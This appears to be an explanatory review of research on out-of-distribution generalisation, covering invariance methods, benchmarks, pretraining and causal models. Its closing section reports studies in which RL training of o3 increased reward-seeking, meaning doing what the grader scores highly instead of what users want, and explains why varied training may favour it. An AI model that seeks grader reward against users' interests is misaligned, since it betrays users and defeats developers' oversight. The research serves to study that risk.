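Most of these experiments used the shifted test data to choose their settings. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) notes that Colored MNIST assumes such access by design. For the film-review sentences, Choe and colleagues chose the settings with the best worst-case accuracy over three test sets, one of which had the reversed punctuation. Grunenwald and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 100 because it gave the best or nearly the best OOD accuracy in 31 of 48 comparisons. For the synthetic regressions, however, Arjovsky and colleagues tuned the penalty on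 one of the training environments.

Tuning the penalty weight doesn't explain all of IRM's gains. For film genres with an inserted word and 20% label noise, IRM scored between 69% and 74% at all four penalty weights, while ERM scored 15%. With the actors' names, however, IRM's overall test accuracy was slightly above ERM's at a weight of 10 and clearly below it at 100.

Ordinary validation would select the wrong penalty weight on Colored MNIST, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments. Someone who chose the weight by accuracy on held-out images from those environments would turn the penalty off. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* suggests reserving a separate environment for validation, which raises the minimum number of environments to four, including the test environment. But a rule based on shape scores higher than one based on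 colour in the validation environment only if more than 25% of the images there have the wrong colour for their label. To choose such an environment, a researcher would need to know in advance that colour is the feature likely to change.

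## Tests on real datasets

When researchers plant a shortcut in a dataset, they can make its relation to the label reverse at test time. Under natural shifts, such a relation may not reverse, and on most real data ordinary training has been hard to beat. The first large comparison used images, and a later one used tables of personal data, whose columns researchers could sort by hand into causes and non-causes.

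### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for OOD generalisation. Their papers used different networks and datasets, and some did not report how they chose their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with thirteen of its rivals under the same conditions. Their software, DomainBed, covers seven image collections:

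- Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, whose environments are artificial
- PACS and OfficeHome, which mix photographs with other styles of picture
- VLCS, which combines four older photograph datasets
- Terra Incognita, the camera-trap images
- DomainNet, a larger mixture of photographs and drawings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each environment in turn as the target. For every target, they tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. All methods used the same pretrained network, ResNet-50, except on the digits, where they used a smaller network. They ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in total.

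They argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they compared three rules. Source validation holds back 20% of the data from each source and picks the settings with the highest accuracy there. Leave-one-out validation trains without one source at a time and scores each model on the source it missed. Target validation uses labelled data from the target, which a real user would not have, so they report it only for comparison. The average accuracies over the seven collections include these:

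| Method | Source validation | Leave-one-out validation | Target validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, had the highest average under every rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM by more than one point. This is not true under leave-one-out validation, where CORAL led by 1.8 points in their own results, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. IRM's deficit under source validation comes mostly from DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% and ERM scored 40.9%. On the other six collections, IRM averaged 70.6% and ERM 70.9%.

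ERM also slightly outperformed published results, averaging 81.9% over four collections, compared with 81.6% for the best earlier result on each. This was partly due to a larger network. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by about 5 points on the five real collections, more than any change of algorithm did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that some rivals might outperform ERM again if they were implemented better.

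The choice of settings mattered most on Colored MNIST. With source validation, ERM scored 51.5% and IRM 52.0%. With target validation, ERM scored 57.8% and IRM 67.7%. These scores are averages over three targets, only one of which reverses the colours. Many of the methods become ERM when their penalty weight is zero, so a tie with ERM in DomainBed may mean that a method doesn't help, or that the selection rule chose a penalty weight too small to have an effect.

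IRM also had little to correct in the real datasets. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) remarked that outside Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. A sketch of a dog, for example, is still labelled "dog". This is covariate shift, under which IRM and ERM reach the same solution given unlimited data. They also doubted that the tasks were realistic, since the easiest way to classify cartoons is to label a few cartoons, and suggested medical images from different hospitals as a better test.

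Later benchmarks followed that suggestion. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS added ten real datasets, including satellite images and tissue slides, on which accuracy fell sharply even for methods that did well on synthetic tasks. NICO++ measured covariate shift and concept shift separately and found that earlier collections covered only a narrow range of both. The 2026 paper extends this kind of controlled comparison to models that combine several types of input. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu et al., 2024) recommends testing each trained model on several target domains and choosing pretrained weights that reveal less about the test data.

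### Sixteen prediction tasks with named features

DomainBed compares algorithms on image datasets, and nobody can list the causal features in a photograph. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests its title question more directly, on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Every feature in these tasks is a named column, such as age or education. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data.

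For each task they consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, then sorted the features into overlapping groups:

- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- **Arguably causal** features include all of these, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.
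- **Anti-causal** features are almost certainly effects of the outcome. Only five tasks had any.

In the diabetes task, the environments are racial groups. Education and former smoking count as causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure is anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

Nastl and Hardt trained nine standard methods, including tree ensembles such as XGBoost and several kinds of neural network. They also trained methods designed for robustness or OOD generalisation, five of which had a causal motivation, including IRM, V-REx and IRM with the information bottleneck. They ran 50 tuning trials for each method and chose settings by accuracy on held-out source data. The main results required 42,000 models.

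In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the source and the target, to within error bars. The arguably causal features did at least as well as the smaller causal set in every task. Using fewer features generally did not reduce the loss of accuracy from source to target either. The loss was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. The causal set had the smaller loss only for hospital mortality, where its model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

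Most surprisingly, adding the anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal features improved target accuracy in all five tasks. On their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in the source, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the target.

The causal methods did not improve on a standard model trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough source environments to apply them. Algorithms that search for causes did not help much either. ICP returned a cause in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm returned weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although the causation probably runs in the other direction.

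The sorting must contain some mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to see whether these mattered. One at a time, they removed each causal feature and added each remaining feature to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. No subset clearly beat the full set, except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Every subset that did so there left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so the exception does not favour causal predictors. The conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, which gives each outcome equal weight.

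The size of the feature sets affects how much the comparison can show:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The causal set for predicting death in hospital has five of the 7,491 features, so it is very unlikely to include every direct cause. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only the causal features mostly predicted the majority outcome, so they performed worse because they had too little information. The arguably causal sets make a fairer comparison, but in tasks like sepsis they are almost the same as the full set. In 15 tasks, models using the arguably causal set and models using all features lost statistically indistinguishable amounts of accuracy in the target domain.

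Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem that direct causes minimise the worst-case error, but doubt that its assumptions hold in data like these. For example, the mechanism that produces the outcome may differ between places. They cite the finding that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. In their simulations, causal features predict best only when the shift is strong.

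They also suggest a simple reason for ERM's success. If environments differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This explanation fits tasks where models lose little accuracy, but it fits less well with the census and traffic tables that Liu and colleagues studied, where most of the large losses came from changes in P(y | x).

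### Hidden common causes

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of non-causal features to hidden confounding. In the food-stamp task, a state's economic policies may affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. If the dataset doesn't include those policies, P(y | x) differs between states. A proxy for them can then improve predictions even if it doesn't cause the outcome.

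An invented example shows how large the benefit can be. The hidden variable U has a mean m that depends on the environment, and W is its proxy:

- U := m + N(0, 1)
- X := U + N(0, 1)
- Y := X + 2U + N(0, 1)
- W := U + N(0, ¼)

Suppose m = 0 in the source. The best rule there that uses only X, the one measured cause, is Y = 2X. Its mean squared error in a target with mean m is 3 + m². The best rule that uses both X and the proxy W is Y = (4X + 4W)/3, with an error of 5/3 + m²/9. At m = 3, the errors are 12 and 2.7. The proxy helps because its own mechanism has not changed. If m stayed at 0 and every reading of W rose by 3, the rule with the proxy would have an error of 17.7, while the rule using only X would still have an error of 3.

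Reddy and colleagues also ran simulations with a known hidden variable, in which adding more proxies reduced the error. Their more general argument uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let φ be the features a model has learned, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment. They derive

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ) + shift terms

The first term measures what the features reveal about the label within each environment, and the second measures what the final classifier does not use. The shift terms measure how the features and labels vary between environments. Reddy and colleagues argue that the shift terms cancel if a hidden variable affects both the features and the label, so a model should learn the relation specific to each environment rather than only the relations that all environments share.

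The proof is less general than they suggest. For features that cause the label, it relies on two inequalities:

I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y) ≤ 0 and I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ) ≥ 0

But the chain rule for mutual information implies that the two left-hand sides are always equal. Both inequalities can therefore hold only if both differences are zero, which hidden confounding does not guarantee.

The evidence from real data is also mixed. Reddy and colleagues tested five methods on eight TableShift datasets, using the feature groups from Nastl and Hardt. Average accuracies in the target were:

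| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (more weight on groups with high error) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features, some of which are probably direct causes that the cautious sorting left out. Adding the remaining features helped only XGBoost and IRM. The figures are averages over five random choices of settings, so they understate what careful tuning could achieve, perhaps especially for IRM and V-REx, which are sensitive to their settings.

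To look for hidden confounding, Reddy and colleagues estimated how much P(x), P(y), P(x | y) and P(y | x) vary between environments, and found that all four do. But other changes, such as separate changes to two mechanisms, could also make all four vary. Some of the estimates are also impossible. The estimated change in P(y | x) for food stamps is 2.1, but a yes-or-no label can carry at most 1 bit of information.

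Hidden confounding remains a plausible explanation for why extra features help. If this explanation is right, it counts against methods that keep only invariant relations, because no set of measured variables in the example above predicts Y the same way everywhere.

### Benchmarks that cannot expose a shortcut

Another reply defends the aim of removing spurious features and blames the tests. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, start from a pattern called accuracy on the line. If researchers train many models and plot each one's accuracy on new source data against its accuracy in the target, the points often lie close to a rising line. More exactly, some constant a and small number ε satisfy

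|Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(target accuracy)| ≤ ε for every model

with a positive. The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 100%, so that 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Many researchers took the pattern to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, since a model that gained source accuracy from such a shortcut would fall below the line.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if its shifts do not worsen the performance of models that rely on spurious features. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen et al. state that a test is useful only if the spurious feature's relation to the label either reverses in the target domain or becomes weak enough there compared with the noise.

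A calculation with invented numbers shows how much weaker it has to be. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. An invariant feature C equals y plus noise with variance 1, and a spurious feature S equals k·y plus noise with variance 1, where k is 1 in the source. Three classifiers use the sign of C, C + ½S and C + S:

| Value of k | C | C + ½S | C + S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (source) | 84% | 91% | 92% |
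| 0.8 | 84% | 89% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| 0 | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| −1 | 84% | 67% | 50% |

At k = 0.8, the shortcut is less reliable, but the classifier that relies on it most still performs best. On a benchmark with this shift, accuracy would be on the line and ERM would perform best. C + S becomes worse than C only when k falls below about 0.41. When the shortcut fully reverses, the ranking reverses too, so classifiers with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy.

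Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that under their conditions for a useful test, source and target accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. They found such a correlation, known as accuracy on the line, in most of the popular datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the study, reports that they also found spurious correlations in a collection of online comments. They recommend choosing benchmarks without accuracy on the line, and not averaging results over datasets, since an average can hide the few that are informative.

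The article's main example is a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model would score better on a test set with the same mix of treated patients if it detected the tube, but the patients who most need a diagnosis do not have a tube yet.

This is a strong argument against using ERM's record as evidence that shortcuts are harmless. But a benchmark that is misspecified for studying shortcuts may still represent the shifts a particular user will meet. If hospitals usually differ as mildly as in the second row of the table, ERM is the right choice for most of them. Choosing only benchmarks where source accuracy is misleading would also overstate how often it is.

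The pattern also depends on which models are plotted. Networks differ both in how well they recognise an animal's shape and in how much they rely on the background, and differences in shape recognition can produce a rising line even when the background is misleading.

### Failures hidden by averaging

A dataset can follow accuracy on the line as a whole and still contain many examples that do not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such examples with a method called OODSelect:

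1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source data and measure each one's accuracy on new source data.
2. Record which target examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset of a given size on which the correlation between source and target accuracy is as low as possible.

Checking every subset would take too long, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. It chooses the subset using one group of models and measures the correlation on another, to guard against finding a pattern that exists only in the first group.

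The largest subsets with a correlation below −0.3 were:

| Dataset | Models | Target examples | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
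| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the X-rays, the task was to tell whether an image showed any abnormality. The correlation was 0.86 over all the target images and −0.60 on the subset. For the camera traps, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images. That subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. The images left out, such as one of a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, looked more like the training data.

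Several checks suggest that the search alone does not explain the subsets. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. On the examples that models misclassified most often, the correlation was near zero, so the method does more than collect difficult cases. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to outliers, gave similar results. The pattern weakened but persisted when the subsets were selected using one type of model architecture and tested on another. Subsets of different sizes, chosen separately, also overlapped more than chance would predict.

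Evidence that the subsets have a recognisable meaning comes mainly from the X-rays, which include medical and demographic records. One category of pleural conditions (disorders of the lining of the lungs) appeared in 68% of the selected subset and 61% of the full target set. The subset also differed significantly in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. For the ordinary photographs, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked AI models to describe what distinguished the subsets, but the descriptions were unreliable.

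Wrong target labels, rather than a spurious feature, could cause a negative correlation. Better models disagree with wrong labels more consistently, so the search would favour those examples. The check on frequently misclassified examples does not fully rule this out, because examples that nearly every model gets wrong cannot show much correlation in either direction. Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain a subset as large as 77%, but hospitals may also differ in what they record as abnormal.

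In the X-ray study, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and on those with an enlarged central part of the chest. Whatever the cause, choosing the model with the highest average accuracy would mean choosing one that is worse for these patients, and the average would not show this.

The subsets may also be specific to models trained on these sources. Vision-language models with no training on the task showed positive correlations on the same subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues do not take this as evidence of robustness, because source and target may be equally new to such models, or both may have been in their training data.

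### Results on harsher shifts

The replies explain why ERM can win on a benchmark even if shortcuts are common, but they do not show that invariance methods do better when shortcuts fail. Reddy and colleagues tested IRM and V-REx, and both did worse than ERM. The argument that benchmarks are misspecified is based on how source and target accuracy are related. OODSelect finds difficult subsets but does not show that a causal method performs better on them.

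Galstyan et al. (2022) found in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that most of these algorithms fail on Colored MNIST because their features are invariant only in the training environments. On tissue slides from several hospitals, enforcing invariance made the features worse for unseen hospitals. Galstyan et al. suggest learning rich features first, then concentrating on the classifier built on them.

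*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tests methods on three datasets with strong spurious features. Most existing methods did poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper's own method improved target accuracy over ERM by 38.9% on bird photographs, 49.5% on face photographs and 6.6% on coloured digits. Large gains over ERM are therefore possible when shortcuts fail, but this method uses a small amount of unlabelled target data and trains the classifier for a range of plausible targets instead of looking for features that are invariant across the sources.

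The type of dataset probably matters too. Zhou and colleagues expect methods that compare environments or groups to do best when a few spurious features change strongly, as in Colored MNIST, and to have less advantage with the subtle, many-sided shifts in DomainBed. The advantage can be small even on Colored MNIST. In their test, IRM scored 72% against ERM's 69% with 500 training images, and 91% against 90% with 2,000.

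Nastl and Hardt place the burden of proof on supporters of causal methods, but they name some natural tasks where earlier research suggests that these methods could help. One is predicting pneumonia deaths among outpatients, using inpatient records. Another is predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. They also mention promising results for a causal method on Terra Incognita and on a version of PACS with added spurious features. These are better candidates than an arbitrary pair of environments because researchers can say in advance which relation is likely to change.

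How often such changes happen matters as much as how harmful they are. In the example with C and S, suppose that k is 0.8 in most targets and −1 in the rest. The classifier that uses both features is 90% accurate when k is 0.8 and 50% accurate when k is −1, while the invariant one is always 84% accurate. The invariant classifier has the higher average accuracy only if the shortcut is reversed in more than 15% of targets. PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita have four environments each, far too few to estimate how often such reversals happen.

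## Large pretrained models and varied training data

Most DomainBed collections have only four environments, but pretraining can now expose a network to far more variety. Pretraining means training on a very large general dataset, such as hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. Fine-tuning is a smaller round of training afterwards, on data for a particular task. If the pretraining images include cows on beaches, in snow and in barns, the network might learn to ignore the background through ordinary training, without any invariance penalty.

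In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) tested how much domain generalisation depends on pretraining, using five DomainBed collections. All their networks started from a version of CLIP, which is trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the similarity between each test image's vector and the vector for its correct label. They excluded images with a similarity below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. Of the remaining images, they treated those above 0.21 as well learned in pretraining and the others as poorly learned.

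They then fine-tuned the networks on the source environments and tested them on the one held out. Average accuracies included these:

| Method | Well-learned images | Poorly learned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the target as well | 91.0% | 75.8% |

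On these collections, CORAL did slightly worse than ERM. It was the only method tested that enforces invariance across environments, which it does by matching features across the sources. MIRO and CLIPood, which both keep the network close to its pretrained state, did much better. Fine-tuning with ERM lowered accuracy on the well-learned images by 8 points, so training on a few source environments made the network lose some of what it had learned in pretraining.

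Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretrained features and mostly fail to learn new ones that generalise. The averages overstate this failure a little, because poorly learned images are harder even for a network trained on the target, and much of the remaining gap comes from the camera-trap images of Terra Incognita. On the poorly learned images there, CLIPood scored 20% and the network trained on the target scored 83%. Averaged over the other four collections, CLIPood was 0.4 points behind that network on well-learned images and 7.6 points behind on poorly learned ones.

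The similarity score does not directly measure what the pretraining data contained. When the researchers found each test image's closest match among 400 million pretraining images, the closeness of the match predicted accuracy only weakly, so having seen similar pictures is not enough for accurate classification. In most collections, the score was also lower when the labelled object was small, as with a car in front of historic buildings.

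### Whether more data cures causal confusion

A model is causally confused if it is wrong about which things cause which. Some AI safety researchers argued in 2022 that larger models and more data may not fix this, because the confusion can come from variables missing from the data.

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of people in shorts buy ice cream when the sun is out and 20% do when it isn't, and that a model is trained on data that records clothes and purchases but not the weather. In one city, 90% of the people in shorts are out in sunshine, so 83% of them buy ice cream. In another, only 30% are out in sunshine, so 41% buy it. Given equal amounts of data from both cities, ERM predicts 62% everywhere unless the model's inputs identify the city. That prediction is wrong even in the two training cities, and more data from them would not change it.

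The error matters more when a model acts on its predictions. For example, handing out shorts would not increase ice cream sales, even though wearing shorts predicts them. A language model learns from a fixed body of text, but when people use it as an agent, its actions can create situations that the text did not cover.

One reply is that a large model can infer the missing variable from other clues, such as the date or the language people are speaking. This may be enough for prediction, which only requires a reliable clue to the environment. Choosing actions also requires identifying what the clue stands for, and passive data may be consistent with several answers.

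Another reply is that the training text discusses causes. Most people learned that smoking causes cancer by reading it rather than by running a trial, and a model could learn it the same way. In 2022, sceptics doubted that models would learn such abstractions robustly, pointing to their uneven performance in mathematics. Language models have since become far better at mathematics, which weakens this argument.

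A model can learn the causal rule and still keep shortcuts that reduce its training error. For example, networks trained on photographs of birds use the background even though the training data include some birds on backgrounds that don't match their habitat. This weakens a more speculative reply, which is that a large enough model should learn the causal rule instead of a long list of shortcuts because the rule summarises the data more compactly.

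Recent evidence on images supports the sceptics. In tests by Sarridis and colleagues, larger image-text models were hardly better than smaller ones on the most misleading combinations. Whether fine-tuning can correct this seems to depend on which features the network has already learned. Wang and colleagues greatly improved accuracy on the hardest bird photographs by fitting only a new classifier to the network's existing features. On images that CLIP had learned poorly, however, the best fine-tuning method gained only 9 points over no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore be better at changing which features a model uses than at supplying missing ones.

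### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that an agent adapts well to new environments and ask what it must know to do so.

Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, which for a classifier could be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Its regret in an environment is the best expected utility possible there minus its own expected utility. The environments differ by local interventions, each of which changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or adding a constant. They also allow mixtures, in which one of several interventions happens at random. The agent may know which shift has occurred.

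By the theorem, if the agent has zero regret under all these shifts, its decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility. If its regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. This model may omit some weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out low-regret decisions.

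The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose X affects Y, and the agent must guess Y without seeing either. We want to know p, the probability that Y = 1 when somebody sets X to 1. We tell the agent about a mixture:

- with probability q, somebody sets X to 1 and leaves Y alone
- otherwise, somebody sets X to 1 and Y to 0

Y is then 1 with probability q·p, so the best guess switches from 0 to 1 when q·p passes ½. An agent that switches at q = 0.625 has revealed that

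p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8

If p is below ½, the same method works with Y set to 1 in the second case. Repeating the test with X set to 0 gives a second probability, and X affects Y if the two probabilities differ. The general proof starts from the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes, recovering one mechanism at a time.

The result assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the utility. This covers classification but excludes most control tasks, although Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to them. The result also assumes that no single policy is best in every environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. Each variable must have finitely many values, and the proof fails for a negligible set of finely balanced cases. The most demanding assumption is that the agent has low regret under interventions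 on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe.

Low regret is also a higher standard than invariance. In the thermometer example, the invariant rule is safe if the thermometer breaks, but it has large regret if the thermometer works, because it is then far less accurate than the best rule. An agent with low regret in both cases has to change its rule when the thermometer changes, which requires knowing how the reading depends on the illness.

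The theorem does not show that any existing model has learned a causal model, because nobody has shown that an existing model has low regret under as many shifts as the theorem requires. High scores on a few benchmark environments do not come close to meeting this condition. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent robust to fewer shifts could be expected to learn only part of the causal graph. "Learned" here means only that the causal model can be recovered from the agent's decisions across all the shifts. The agent need not store a graph or reason with one.

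The theorem also implies that if the training data fit two causal graphs equally well, no algorithm can guarantee low regret under all the shifts, since one could then infer the correct graph from its decisions. Labelled examples from one environment usually fit several graphs, as in the two-worlds example. Pretraining can help only if its data, or the assumptions built into the network, distinguish between these graphs.

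### Reward models

Some developers of language models try to remove shortcuts directly. After pretraining, they often train a reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning (RL) to make the language model produce answers that score well. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. With scores r₁ and r₂, the probability it gives to the first answer being preferred is

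1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

If a superficial property, such as length or a stock phrase, correlates with the preferred answers, the reward model may learn to reward that property, and the language model then learns to produce it.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a reward model called CausalRM. It splits the network's internal summary of an answer into two vectors, one meant for causal factors and the other for everything else. Training then combines four demands:

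- The causal vector alone must predict which answer is preferred.
- Both vectors must carry as little information as possible.
- Together they must still allow a decoder to reconstruct the original summary.
- A second predictor tries to guess the preference from the non-causal vector, and the network learns to make it fail.

CausalRM picked the better answer 85.6% of the time on mathematical problems from collections not used in training, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. On new dialogue data, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. The standard model was slightly better on three of the 13 datasets. Language models trained with CausalRM solved 89.6% of the problems from the new mathematical collections, compared with 83.1% for those trained with the standard model.

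Yang and colleagues also planted a shortcut in the dialogue training data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If they added it to each answer independently, the answer with the phrase was the preferred one in 94% of the pairs where only one answer had it. In the test data, 30% of both kinds of answer had the phrase, so it didn't predict which answer was preferred. Compared with training on unaltered data, the standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

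This is a large improvement, but it is not clear that the split into two vectors explains it. The planted phrase predicts preference, so the first demand pulls it into the causal vector and the fourth pushes it out of the other. These two demands don't distinguish a phrase that happens to go with good answers from whatever makes them good, and the method has no second environment to compare. An earlier reward model that limits information but doesn't split it lost only 4.0 points, so compression probably accounts for much of the benefit. The test also only made the phrase uninformative, whereas Colored MNIST reverses the correlation between colour and label.

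### Whether findings about a model's internals carry over

Transportability theory may also apply to interpretability research, in which researchers look for the parts of a language model that represent a concept or control a behaviour, often by changing the model's internal activations and observing the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that many such findings fail in new conditions. For example, an edit that changes a fact in a model may stop working when someone rephrases the question. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

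They suggest that transportability criteria might predict which prompts an edit will work on before anyone makes the edit, but leave the question open. Suppose, for example, that a change to a model's activations makes it refuse 90% of direct harmful requests and 40% of those disguised as fiction. If 80% of the test prompts are direct, the overall refusal rate is 80%. If only 20% of users' prompts are direct, it falls to 50%. The network's weights are the same for every prompt, so reweighting the results by type of prompt gives the right answer, as reweighting by age did in the Los Angeles trial. This holds only if the types capture everything relevant and the researchers tested each one.

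Transporting the finding to another model is harder. The other model has different weights, so any of its internal mechanisms may differ, and a selection diagram would need an S node for each one. No finding can then be transported without a further assumption about what the two models share.

### When variety favours the wrong strategy

More varied training can also spread unwanted behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Varying the coin's position would expose that shortcut but not reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will score highly and does that, whatever its users want.

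Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. Apollo Research, which studies misaligned behaviour in AI systems and took part in the work, concludes that RL can increase reward-seeking during training.

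*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that earns reward in that round's environment. A trick that works in only one environment starts with a weight of one in a thousand, while reward-seeking works in every environment but starts at one in a million. After 20 rounds in the trick's environment, both have doubled 20 times, so the trick is still 1,000 times as common. If the 20 rounds are split evenly over ten environments,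 each with its own trick, each trick doubles only twice. Reward-seeking still doubles 20 times and ends up about 260 times as common as any one trick.

*Physics of RL* uses its own toy model to reach a similar conclusion, that enough extra variety can make reward-seeking dominate by the end even if it is rarer at the start. Both this model and the calculation above assume that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over to the others. A reader of *Physics of RL* replied that arithmetic also works across environments and is not reward-seeking. The same pressure therefore favours useful general skills too, so how widely a strategy works does not show whether it is good.

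An invariance penalty would not solve this problem either. The grader assigns the reward in every training environment, so the rule "do what the grader will score highly" is fully invariant across them. The rule fails only where the grader's judgement conflicts with the users' interests. Training could discourage it only if some environments contained such conflicts and the reward there followed the users' interests, which would require a better grader.

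Varied training data can stop a model from relying on an unwanted feature only if that feature's relation to the label or reward varies during training. For example, a network can learn to ignore the pasture from photographs of cows on a thousand farms, but if every farm puts yellow tags in its cows' ears, the photographs won't train it to ignore the tags.
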